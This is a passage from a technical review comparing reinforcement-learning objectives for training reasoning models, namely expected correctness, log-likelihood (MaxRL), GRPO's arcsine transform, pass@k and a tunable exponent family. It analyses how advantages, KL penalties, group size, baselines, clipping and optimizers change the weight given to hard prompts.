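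Davis and Recht give less weight to such differences. They compare the choice of transform to the choice between logistic loss and hinge loss, two standard ways to train a classifier that give comparable results with enough data. But both of those losses are convex in the classifier's score, and their gradients stay large on examples that the classifier gets badly wrong, while the gradient of p nearly vanishes on such examples. The case for a surrogate depends on this difference, which the analogy leaves out.

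That case supports log p as a route to high accuracy, but it doesn't show that log p is the right goal. Aouali and Sakhi make this distinction in their work on recommendation systems. Their weighted log-likelihood objectives produced the best policies and were much less sensitive to batch size and learning rate than objectives that estimate expected reward. However, the weighted objectives were such inaccurate estimates of a policy's actual value that Aouali and Sakhi omitted the errors from their chart, and they warn against using these objectives to choose between finished policies.

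For a reasoning model, the equivalent is to train on log p and choose among saved versions of the model by their average pass rate on held-out prompts. If the pass rates on two prompts move from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.02, the average pass rate falls but the average log p rises. The developer should go back to the earlier version if log p is only a means of raising the average pass rate, and keep the new one if log p is the goal.

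## The view that the transform is a design choice

Both objectives belong to the family that Davis and Recht consider, which averages some increasing transform h of the pass rate over the prompts. A developer can also choose other members of the family, and the best one may depend on what the model is for. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p) is h′(p) · ∇p, so each prompt's weight is the derivative of h, and choosing a transform means choosing how much each prompt counts. Multiplying h by a constant only rescales the learning rate, so only the ratios between the weights of different prompts matter.

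### How the advantages determine the transform

Developers write a rule for computing each rollout's advantage and rarely write down h. They usually justify the rule as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht's main result is that such a rule determines h even if the developers had no objective in mind.

The reason is short. Correct rollouts contribute ∇p to the average score function, and because the average over all rollouts is zero, incorrect rollouts contribute −∇p. If the rule gives every correct rollout the advantage b and every incorrect one the advantage a, the expected update is therefore

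b · ∇p + a · (−∇p) = (b − a) · ∇p

The prompt weight is the gap between the two advantages, a and b. In a real group of rollouts, a and b depend on how many of the other rollouts succeeded, so the weight is the average gap.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards doesn't change the objective, but dividing by anything that varies with the pass rate does. If a prompt has a pass rate of 0.01 and the baseline is the pass rate, a success gets an advantage of 0.99 and a failure gets −0.01, so the gap is 1, as it would be without a baseline. GRPO then divides both advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 0.1, giving 9.95 and −0.10, a gap of about 10. Dividing by the mean reward instead gives 99 and −1, a gap of 100, which is the log-likelihood weight.

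The result also works in reverse. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) shows how to turn any smooth h into advantages by multiplying GRPO's advantages by h′(p) · √(p(1 − p)), with the observed fraction of successes in place of p. For the logarithm, this factor is √((1 − p)/p), which is about 10 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.1 at 0.99. A developer can therefore switch objectives by changing one line of existing GRPO code, which is a large part of the appeal of treating h as a setting.

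### The main transforms compared

The weights of the best-known transforms differ by orders of magnitude at the extremes.

| Transform h(p) | Prompt weight h′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm, log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Idealized GRPO, 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |
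| Pass@8, 1 − (1 − p)^8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 7.46 | 0.06 | less than 10^−13 |

GRPO's weight per unit of pass rate falls from 10 at a pass rate of 1% to 2 at 50%, then rises back to 10 at 99%. GRPO therefore lies between expected correctness and log-likelihood on hard prompts, but on easy ones it puts more weight than either on removing the last few failures. Cutting a failure rate from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.009 to the objective under both expected correctness and log-likelihood, 0.14 under GRPO's transform and 2.3 under log-odds.

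Someone who needs a very dependable system might want that, but nobody seems to have chosen the arcsine for this reason. Thrampoulidis and colleagues identify it as a variance-stabilizing transformation, a standard tool for comparing proportions. The observed success rate in a group of N rollouts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which depends on the pass rate p. After the transformation, the standard deviation is roughly 1/√N at any pass rate. This is useful for measurement, but it doesn't determine how much an improvement on each prompt is worth. Davis and Recht say they aren't sure why the arcsine would be a good choice.

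Some developers remove the second rise by multiplying GRPO's advantages by the observed failure rate. The weight becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is 9.95 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.10 at 0.99. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, prioritized sampling effectively did this in training the language model Kimi 1.5, and the weighting corresponds to the transform arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). They read the second term, which is largest at p = 0.5, as a regularizer that encourages the model to keep some probability on alternative solution paths. Drawing a prompt twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight, so a curriculum that favors hard problems changes the objective's transform h even if the loss function stays the same.

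### Training on pass@k for a single k

Pass@k is the transform with the most obvious practical motivation. The derivative of pass@k, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is the right weight for a system that makes k attempts and has a verifier to pick out a success.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, explain the weight as a trade-off between responses. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. At a pass rate of 0.5, at least one of ten attempts already succeeds 99.9% of the time, so putting more probability on the correct answers barely helps. They argue that it is better to use that probability to explore other responses. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, training worked best when the k in the objective matched the k in the evaluation, as we would expect if the transform is a design choice.

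In the table, pass@8 gives the prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 about 119 times the weight of the prompt at 0.5, whereas the logarithm gives it 50 times the weight. Yet the pass@8 weight barely varies among very hard prompts, because it can never exceed 8. A prompt at 0.001 gets only 7% more weight than one at 0.01, compared with ten times as much under the logarithm. The multiplier of the average score over correct rollouts, p · h′(p), is largest at p = 1/k. Training on pass@8 therefore concentrates on prompts that the model solves about one time in eight, with little emphasis on those that are much easier or much harder. A larger k moves this focus toward harder prompts, but no single k matches the logarithm's weight there. At a pass rate of 0.01, the best choice is k = 100, which gives a weight of 37, compared with 100 under the logarithm.

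Two methods that both aim at pass@k can also have different transforms, and so treat the hardest prompts differently. Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked out the objective behind an existing method that adjusts GRPO's advantages to favor pass@k. With many rollouts per prompt, the method maximizes the arcsine of the square root of pass@k, apart from a constant. For k = 8, this objective gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.0001 about ten times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.01, while plain pass@8 weights the two almost equally.

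A better estimator can also improve results without any change to the transform. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) compares two estimators for the same objective. The older one, PKPO, gives every rollout an advantage of zero or more. The paper's own, MaxPO, subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group sum to zero. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 2.4% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 5.2% for a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion. It also cut gradient variance by 77% on the Llama model. Both estimators use the same h, so a gap of this size between methods with different transforms could easily have a cause other than h.

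### A dial between the two objectives

Zheng proposes a family of transforms with the weight p^(−γ), where the developer sets γ. The transform is (p^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) for γ ≠ 1 and log p for γ = 1. Setting γ to 0 gives expected correctness, and setting it to 1 gives log-likelihood. At γ = 0.5, the weight is 1/√p, which is close to GRPO's on hard prompts but doesn't rise on easy ones. Values of γ above 1 favor hard prompts more than log-likelihood does.

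Economists use the same formula, with income in place of the pass rate, to express aversion to inequality, and γ has much the same meaning here. In the earlier example, moving from pass rates of 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.02 lowers the objective for small γ and raises it for γ above about 0.86. A developer who finds that change unacceptable but still wants extra weight on hard prompts could choose a γ of 0.5.

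How should anyone choose γ? Zheng points out that comparing values at the same learning rate is unfair, because a larger γ makes the weights larger and so takes bigger steps. His criterion therefore fixes the length of the update and asks how much a given evaluation metric improves. Suppose the metric is the sum over prompts of some function v(p), and let ℓ be the squared length of ∇p on a prompt. For a short step, the improvement per unit of length is

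U(γ) = Σ v′(p) · w(p) · ℓ / √(Σ w(p)² · ℓ)

The numerator measures how well the update agrees with the metric, and the denominator is the length of the update before rescaling. Extra weight on a hard prompt increases both, so it helps only if the prompt responds well to training and the metric rewards the gain. Zheng concludes that γ = 1 is a useful reference point but not a universal optimum.

The formula relies on what he calls a prompt-separable approximation, which treats the gradients of different prompts as orthogonal, so that training on one prompt neither helps nor harms any other. Real models share their parameters across prompts, and the approximation leaves out the interference that Barakat and colleagues measured.

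Even where the approximation holds, the criterion is less informative than it seems, because the direction that improves a metric fastest over a short step is the metric's own gradient. The best possible weight is therefore always v′(p). If the metric is average accuracy, v′(p) is 1, and the criterion picks γ = 0 at any pass rates. The following figures, calculated for this reference, apply the criterion to two prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01, where each pass rate is a sigmoid of its own parameter. The percentages give the improvement as a share of the best that any weights could achieve.

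| Metric | Improvement with γ = 0 | Improvement with γ = 1 | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 100% | 49% | 0 |
| Average pass@8 | 25% | 97% | 1.22 |
| Average log p | 49% | 100% | 1 |

The best γ depends on the metric, as Zheng says, but mostly because the criterion favors training on whatever one intends to measure. The criterion covers only the effect of one short step, so it can't be used to test the argument for the logarithm as a surrogate, which was that it could lead to higher accuracy in the long run.

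The effect can be large. Suppose two runs train on the same two prompts, one following expected correctness and the other log-likelihood, both in tiny steps of equal length. This table, also calculated for this reference, gives each run's average pass rate after its parameters have moved a given total distance.

| Total distance moved | Expected correctness | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
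| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Expected correctness is ahead at first because it concentrates on the easier prompt. But it keeps raising that prompt's pass rate toward 0.99, where there is little left to gain, before it makes much progress on the other. At a distance of 6, its pass rates are 0.99 and 0.12, compared with 0.88 and 0.74 for log-likelihood. With average accuracy as the metric, Zheng's criterion would have picked γ = 0 at every step and ended with the lower average. His full selection rule also subtracts a penalty for sampling noise, but the noise grows with γ, so the penalty would only reinforce that choice. The best transform can therefore depend on the length of training as well as on the metric.

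Zheng's paper contains proofs, stylized curves and pseudocode but no language-model training, so it gives no evidence that choosing γ by this criterion improves a real model. There is some evidence for this family of losses itself. Other researchers had already used such losses to cope with wrong labels, and Lin and Ie (2026) independently arrived at the same weights in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, which uses q for the exponent. They show that under idealized training, the time needed to learn a prompt with a very low starting pass rate p₀ grows as (1/p₀)^(1−q) for q below 1. At q = 0.75, a prompt with a starting pass rate ten times lower takes about 1.8 times as long to learn.

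They then trained Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and on HotPotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They report that training with a high enough exponent succeeded from starting points where GRPO failed entirely. In one comparison, they trained a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters at q = 0.75, without instructions describing the task. On all three datasets, it matched or beat a GRPO-trained model that had such instructions, whether scored by majority vote over 16 samples or by the best of the 16.

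These results make an intermediate exponent a serious option, but they don't test Zheng's rule for finding one, because Lin and Ie fixed the exponent in advance. They also replaced the verifier's mark with the probability that the model gives the reference answer after a sampled chain of thought. That probability provides a training signal even when no rollout is correct, so their successes starting from very low pass rates may not carry over to training with marks of 1 and 0.

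### When the transform changes the optimum

Davis and Recht remark that every increasing h has the same optimum in a flexible enough model. This is correct for the objective they write down, but many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). With this penalty, the optimum depends on h even if the model can represent any distribution.

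The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This divergence is the average, over the trained model's rollouts, of the logarithm of the ratio between a rollout's new probability and its probability under the base model. On one prompt, the penalized objective is h(p) − β · KL. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the penalty for marks of 1 and 0. Let p₀ be the base model's pass rate. The cheapest way to reach a pass rate of p is to multiply the probabilities of all correct rollouts by one common factor and those of all incorrect rollouts by another. This preserves the base model's preferences within each group, and the divergence is then

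p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

The derivative of this cost with respect to p is logit p − logit p₀, where logit p stands for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). At an optimum between 0 and 1, the marginal benefit of a higher pass rate equals its marginal cost:

h′(p) = β · (logit p − logit p₀)

For expected correctness, h′(p) is 1, and the condition becomes

logit p = logit p₀ + 1/β

which agrees with Dymetman's solution. Training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), whatever they were at the start. For log-likelihood, h′(p) is 1/p, and the condition becomes

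1/p = β · (logit p − logit p₀)

This equation has no closed-form solution but is easy to solve numerically. With β = 0.2, expected correctness multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148. A prompt that starts with a 0.001 probability of a correct answer then ends at about 0.13 under expected correctness and about 0.66 under log-likelihood. These values and the others in the table were calculated for this reference.

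| Base model's pass rate | Optimum under expected correctness | Optimum under log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the exact optima of an unrestricted model, so slow learning and unlucky sampling don't explain the gap. Under expected correctness, solving a prompt adds at most 1 to the objective, which at β = 0.2 is too little to outweigh the penalty for moving far from the base model. Under log-likelihood, raising a very low pass rate has a much greater benefit, so the model moves further. The two optima are nearly the same on prompts that the base model solves at least a tenth of the time.

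By lowering β, a developer could get the same effect with expected correctness as with log-likelihood on a single prompt, but not on both prompts at once. With β = 0.132, expected correctness brings the prompt at 0.001 to 0.66, as log-likelihood does at the original β. But it brings the prompt at 0.01 to 0.95, compared with 0.82 under log-likelihood. Matching both would take a separate β for each prompt, which amounts to weighting the prompts again.

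With GRPO's idealized transform, by contrast, the weight grows faster than the marginal penalty as p approaches 1, and at β = 0.2 the optimum for the prompt at 0.001 is a pass rate of exactly 1. In a finite group the weight stays bounded, so the optimum would be slightly lower.

How much this matters in practice depends on β. At β = 0.05, both expected correctness and log-likelihood raise the success probability of the prompt that starts at 0.001 to above 0.99999. Without a penalty, the remark by Davis and Recht holds again. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty. If the penalty is kept and is substantial, the choice of h determines which of the hardest prompts the fully trained model will solve.

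## How group size, baselines and normalization change the objective

To compute advantages, developers estimate a prompt's pass rate p as K/N, where K is the number of correct rollouts in a group of N. Using this estimate adds noise and can also change the objective. Most advantage rules are nonlinear in K/N, and the average of a nonlinear function of a noisy estimate usually differs from the function's value at p. The average prompt weights in a real run can therefore be far from the idealized 1/p or 1/√(p(1 − p)).

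### Dividing by N or by K

Write r_i for the mark of rollout i and S_i for its score function. Without a baseline, REINFORCE estimates the gradient on a prompt as

(1/N) · Σ r_i S_i

and MaxRL estimates it as

(1/K) · Σ r_i S_i, or zero if K = 0.

Each term r_i S_i has the expected value ∇p, so the REINFORCE estimate averages ∇p at any group size. For MaxRL, there are two cases. If K is at least 1, the estimate is the average score of K independent draws from the model's correct rollouts. Its expected value is the average score over correct rollouts, which is ∇p / p, whatever K happens to be. If K is 0, the estimate is zero. Since a group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the expected estimate is

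(1 − (1 − p)^N) · ∇p / p

and the prompt weight is (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p. This is the weight of the series for log p when it stops after N terms, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves. Davis and Recht had derived the same finite-sample objective for a method that averages over successes and skips groups without any.

The weight falls short of the log-likelihood weight only because of the skipped groups. The gap is largest on the hardest prompts, because the weight cannot exceed N. With 16 rollouts, prompts with pass rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 get weights of 15.9 and 16.0, compared with 1,000 and 10,000 under log-likelihood. Reaching 90% of the log-likelihood weight takes about 2.3/p rollouts for a prompt with pass rate p, or 230 when p is 0.01.

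Increasing the group size from 16 to 160 rollouts cuts the variance of the REINFORCE gradient estimate to a tenth without changing the gradient being estimated. Under MaxRL, it also changes the target, raising the weight on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 from 14.9 to 80. Splitting 16 rollouts into two groups of eight and averaging the two estimates changes nothing under REINFORCE, but under MaxRL it lowers the weight on that prompt from 14.9 to 7.7. With groups of one, the two estimators are identical.

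This complicates the usual advice on group size, which treats it as a question of noise. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, study RLOO with a fixed number of rollouts per update, divided among B prompts. They show that the mean squared error of the gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BN) + c₃/(BN(N − 1))

where c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, and c₂ and c₃ measure the noise within a prompt. Larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so the first term grows as the last one shrinks, and the error is smallest at N = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Gong and colleagues estimate this ratio at the start of training, at step 25, and then every 50 steps from step 50, and adjust the group size each time. They report better models than with fixed group sizes. RLOO has the same objective at every group size, so these adjustments are harmless. The same procedure would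 change MaxRL's objective in the middle of a run, and the group size with the least error might be too small to give hard prompts the weight the developer wanted.

### Baselines and the random divisor

A baseline b can vary from group to group. For expected correctness, it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it is independent of the rollout whose reward it adjusts:

E[(r_i − b) · S_i] = E[r_i S_i] − E[b] · E[S_i] = ∇p

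If the baseline b is independent of S_i, then E[b · S_i] = E[b] · E[S_i], which is zero because E[S_i] is zero. RLOO's baseline, the mean reward of the other N − 1 rollouts, is independent of S_i.

Many implementations subtract the mean of the whole group, K/N, which includes the rollout's own reward. That part of the baseline is correlated with S_i and removes ∇p / N on average. The expected gradient is then (N − 1)/N times the true one, as Gong and colleagues note. This has little practical importance, because the factor is the same for every prompt and the learning rate can absorb it. RLOO's advantage is

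r_i − (K − r_i)/(N − 1) = N/(N − 1) · (r_i − K/N)

so RLOO and mean subtraction differ only by the constant N/(N − 1), which is 16/15 for groups of 16.

The usual proof that a constant baseline leaves REINFORCE's expected gradient unchanged fails for MaxRL. Subtracting b from every mark in MaxRL's formula adds the term −(b/K) · Σ S_i. K is the number of successes among the same rollouts whose scores are summed, so it is correlated with those scores, and the term's expectation doesn't factor and need not be zero. With groups of two and no baseline, MaxRL's weight is 2 − p. With a constant baseline of 0.5, groups with one success contribute ∇p on average and groups with two successes contribute (p/2) · ∇p, for a total weight of 1 + p/2. The baseline therefore changes an objective that favors hard prompts into one that slightly favors easy ones.

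MaxRL instead subtracts the average score of the whole group, (1/N) · Σ S_i. This is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to vary along with the estimate, so that subtracting it can cancel noise. Its divisor is fixed, so its average is zero and the expected gradient stays the same. The estimate becomes

Σ (r_i/K − 1/N) · S_i

and taking out a factor of 1/N leaves the advantage N · r_i/K − 1. This equals (r_i − K/N) / (K/N), the mean-subtracted reward divided by the mean.

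When every rollout fails, the term containing K is zero, but the control variate would still give each rollout an advantage of −1. Zheng keeps these advantages, while MaxRL sets them to zero, which changes the objective slightly.

To see by how much, recall that the prompt weight is the average gap between the advantages of a correct and an incorrect rollout. Take one rollout and suppose that the other N − 1 all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(N − 1). If this rollout succeeds, then K = 1 and its advantage is N − 1. If it also fails, its advantage is −1 with the control variate and 0 without it. Dropping the control variate therefore narrows the gap from N to N − 1. If any other rollout succeeds, nothing changes. The average weight falls by (1 − p)^(N − 1), which is exactly the last term of the series

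1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(N − 1)

that makes up the original weight. With N − 1 terms left, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)) / p.

Dropping the term lowers the weight from 14.9 to 14.0 for groups of 16 at a pass rate of 0.01. For groups of two, the weight becomes 1 at every pass rate, so MaxRL as implemented has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE. Tajwar and colleagues say that dropping the term is simpler and works better in practice. This is plausible because, at a pass rate of 0.01, the many groups of 16 without a success would contribute only about 6% of the expected gradient.

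### The advantages in a group of 16

The table gives the advantage of a correct rollout, followed by that of an incorrect one, in a group of 16.

| Correct rollouts | Mean subtraction | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.94 and −0.06 | 3.87 and −0.26 | 15 and −1 |
| K = 8 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| K = 15 | 0.06 and −0.94 | 0.26 and −3.87 | 0.07 and −1 |

Within each row, the ratio between the two advantages is the same for all three methods. A lone success always gets an advantage 15 times as large as a failure's, with the opposite sign. Given the same group, the methods therefore update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update.

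That difference determines which prompts dominate a batch. One rough measure is the sum of the absolute advantages in a group, which is 2K(N − K)/N for mean subtraction, 2√(K(N − K)) for GRPO and 2(N − K) for MaxRL. In a batch with one group from each row, the group with a single success accounts for 16% of the total under mean subtraction, 25% under GRPO and 62% under MaxRL. The evenly split group accounts for 68%, 51% and 33%, respectively. The group with 15 successes accounts for only 4% under MaxRL, while under GRPO it has the same 25% share as the group with one success. These shares ignore differences in the size and direction of the score functions, so they only approximate each prompt's effect on the model.

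*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) uses MaxRL's advantages to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs that a verification tool can prove correct. When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1. Under GRPO, the success would get 2.65. Yang saw no large or consistent difference in final performance between the two rules in early exploratory runs, though he says these were not a controlled comparison. He chose MaxRL's division by the mean for its analytical properties and doesn't claim that it performs better.

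A method's prompt weight at group size N is the gap between the two advantages, averaged over all possible results for the other N − 1 rollouts. We calculated the weights below for this report to compare groups of 16 and 128 rollouts with the idealized values.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 1.93 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| GRPO, 128 rollouts | 1.99 | 8.26 | 10.9 |
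| GRPO, idealized | 2 | 10.05 | 31.6 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 2.00 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| MaxRL, 128 rollouts | 2.00 | 72.1 | 119 |
| Log-likelihood | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |

In practice, GRPO gives hard prompts much less extra weight than it would under its idealized formula. With 16 rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 1.9 times the weight of one at 0.5, whereas the idealized ratio is 5. For MaxRL the ratio is 7, compared with 50 for exact log-likelihood. An experiment with the two methods at this group size therefore compares two fairly moderate reweightings.

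The table also shows that the claim that additional rollouts improve MaxRL's objective itself needs qualifying, because they change GRPO's objective too, and on hard prompts they bring it somewhat closer to log-likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues are right that GRPO never reaches log-likelihood, because its weights level off at those of the arcsine transform. Of the methods discussed here, only REINFORCE and RLOO keep the same objective at every group size.

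Implementations of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that the objective moves toward expected correctness as this constant grows. Tajwar and colleagues use 10^−6, which is negligible next to the standard deviation of 0.24 in a group with one success.

### Noise from rare successes

Giving a hard prompt more weight also amplifies the noise in its gradient estimate. Zheng splits this noise into two parts. Before any control variate, both REINFORCE and MaxRL multiply the average score of the group's correct rollouts by a scale a that depends on K. REINFORCE has a = K/N, while MaxRL has a = 1 if there is any success and 0 otherwise. Let μ be the expected score of a correct rollout, which is ∇log p, and let V be the total variance of the scores among correct rollouts. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

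Var(a) · ‖μ‖² + E[a²/K] · V

with a²/K taken as zero when K = 0. The term with Var(a) is success-count noise. It arises because the length of the update depends on how many rollouts happened to succeed. The term with V arises because correct rollouts differ from one another, so an average over only a few of them points in a partly random direction.

Zheng's family of transforms, with weights p^(−γ), gradually varies the scale a as γ increases. For a group with one success in 16, a is 0.06 at γ = 0 (REINFORCE), 0.28 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 (MaxRL), and about 3.1 at γ = 1.5. A group with 16 successes still has a scale of 1 at γ = 1.5. For any γ above 1, the update is therefore largest when it is based on the fewest successes.

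The next table, also calculated for this reference, applies Zheng's formula to groups of 16, with ‖μ‖² = V = 1, as in his illustration.

| | Squared length of the expected gradient | Success-count noise | Noise among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| REINFORCE, p = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| MaxRL, p = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00002 | 0.135 |
| MaxRL, p = 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.126 | 0.143 |

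On the hard prompt alone, the total noise is about 12 times the squared length of the expected gradient under either method. MaxRL magnifies signal and noise by nearly the same factor, so its estimate for that prompt is no less reliable than REINFORCE's. But when the two prompts share a batch and their gradients are unrelated, the ratio of noise to squared signal is 0.40 under MaxRL, compared with 0.19 under REINFORCE. The hard prompt produces two-thirds of MaxRL's noise but only 2% of its squared signal.

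Larger groups reduce the noise considerably. For MaxRL on the hard prompt, the success-count noise falls from 5.7 times the squared signal with 16 rollouts to 0.05 times with 300, because nearly every group then contains a success. A larger batch of prompts also averages out some of the noise. Tajwar and colleagues found that maze runs with only four rollouts per prompt could collapse when the batch was small. They suspected gradient noise and used batches of 256 prompts when comparing group sizes.

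They also measured directly how the control variate affects gradient noise. They drew groups of 4 to 128 rollouts per prompt from pools generated in advance, and computed the total variance of the resulting gradients with and without the control variate. The pools covered 16 prompts from GSM8K, 16 from a larger mathematics set, and 256 mazes. The control variate lowered the variance at every group size, most in small groups and very little in large ones. No theorem guarantees this reduction, so the measurement is important, but each variance estimate uses only four sampled gradients.

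Raw variance doesn't allow a fair comparison between methods whose gradients differ in length, so Tajwar and colleagues divided the variance by the squared length of the average gradient, using 64 sampled gradients per group size. On image classification, mazes and GSM8K, this ratio fell for MaxRL as the groups grew, with a similar trend for GRPO and RLOO. This shows that larger groups make MaxRL's gradient more accurate despite its emphasis on rare successes. On image classification and GSM8K, however, they held the batch of prompts fixed, so the ratio leaves out the noise from drawing different prompts at each step. That noise could be large for a method in which a few rare successes dominate the batch.

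### Clipping, reused rollouts and optimizers

The weights derived so far apply to plain gradient steps on rollouts from the current model. Many training systems depart from this, often by taking several steps on the same rollouts to save computation. They then usually add the clipping rule of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The rule uses the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the rollout. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it falls below 1 − ε.

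Clipping could undo part of the reweighting. Suppose ε is 0.2. A token in a group's only success has an advantage of 15, and a token in one of 15 successes has an advantage of 0.07. Both stop contributing to the gradient once their probability has risen by 20%. The first token reaches that limit much sooner, but if training reuses the rollouts long enough for both to reach it, the 225-fold difference in their advantages no longer affects how far their probabilities move.

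Reusing rollouts also makes the divisor out of date. K/N estimates the pass rate of the model that generated the rollouts. Even if the update corrects perfectly for the change in the model, its expected value in a large group is ∇p divided by the old pass rate. If the pass rate has since risen from 0.01 to 0.02, the prompt still gets a weight of 100 instead of 50. Tajwar and colleagues avoided both problems by taking one step per batch of fresh rollouts, so every probability ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. They leave PPO-style training to future work, so their experiments don't test whether clipping or reuse changes the weights.

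Developers often also limit the norm of the whole batch's gradient. This preserves the relative weights within a batch but shrinks unusually large updates, such as those MaxRL is likely to produce when a batch contains several rare successes. If each batch had only one prompt and the limit always applied, mean subtraction, GRPO and MaxRL would take identical steps, because their advantages within a group are proportional.

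Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradient usually is, so multiplying every gradient by 100 has practically no effect. If each prompt had its own parameter, Adam would cancel most of the difference between the weights 1 and 1/p, and the large gap in learning times in the one-parameter calculation would mostly disappear. If all prompts affect the same parameters, Adam preserves their relative weights within a batch. A language model is somewhere in between, and Tajwar and colleagues don't report how much of the reweighting remains after Adam's rescaling.

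Adam's momentum may cause another problem. The optimizer steps along a running average of recent gradients, so the gradient from one rare success keeps moving the model in later steps. With a common setting, that gradient still has 35% of its initial contribution after ten steps. Yang suggests, without proof, that noisy updates from rare successes can persist through later groups that provide no signal, and that this might help explain why some of his training runs deteriorated.

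The choice of optimizer also matters for interpreting the image-classification experiment in which REINFORCE failed to learn. Tajwar and colleagues trained the classifier with stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale gradients. They tried learning rates from 0.001 to 1.0 and used 0.1 for every method. At the initial pass rate of about 0.001, the log-likelihood gradient is about 1,000 times as long as the expected-correctness gradient, but the highest rate they tried was only ten times the one they used, so the sweep couldn't make up for the difference in scale. Rerunning the experiment with Adam would help show how much of REINFORCE's failure came from its small gradients and how much from how it weights the images relative to one another.

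## Whether rarely solved questions become learnable

A model can fail to learn a hard prompt because its correct answers have too little weight in the update or because it never answers correctly. The log-likelihood objective addresses only the first problem, by giving correct answers more weight.

### How often a group contains a success

A group of N rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

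| Pass rate | One group of 16 | One group of 128 | Ten groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The last column describes a run that goes through its prompts ten times at a constant pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01, most prompts yield at least one success, so the weight given to that success matters. At 0.0001, about 98% of prompts never yield one, and no choice of weight can make up for that.

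Before a small correction for dropped groups, MaxRL's weight on a prompt is the probability that at least one of N rollouts is correct, divided by the pass rate p. This weight can't exceed N, however rare success is. At a pass rate of 0.01, it is about 15 with 16 rollouts and 72 with 128, compared with 100 for the exact log-likelihood.

When the pass rate p is far below 1/N, nearly every group of N rollouts that contains a success contains exactly one. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 0.001, 99% of them do. In those groups, MaxRL's estimate without a baseline is exactly N times REINFORCE's. So with 16 rollouts, MaxRL takes a step 16 times as large when a very hard prompt is solved, but the first success doesn't come any sooner. At a pass rate of 0.0001, it takes 625 groups on average.

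The larger step helps only because the batch also contains easier prompts. If every prompt were this hard, raising REINFORCE's learning rate would produce practically the same updates.

A prompt's pass rate can also rise before the model ever solves it, because training on other prompts changes the same parameters. A model that gets better at medium-sized mazes will probably get better at large ones too, and a prompt with an initial pass rate of 0.0001 could reach 0.01 before its first correct rollout. The table is therefore too pessimistic for sets of closely related prompts.

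In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a subset of the Open-R1 prompts. Its pass@1 was 26.5%, but its pass@256 was 81.3%. They conclude that prompts go unsolved mostly because the groups of sampled responses are small, not because the model can't solve them. That seems right for most of this set, although nearly a fifth of the prompts went unsolved in 256 attempts. They also note that developers usually filter training prompts for moderate difficulty, for example by keeping only those with two to five correct responses out of eight. Such a filter leaves few prompts with a pass rate near 0.001, so the hardest part of the dispute doesn't arise.

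### Sampling until a success appears

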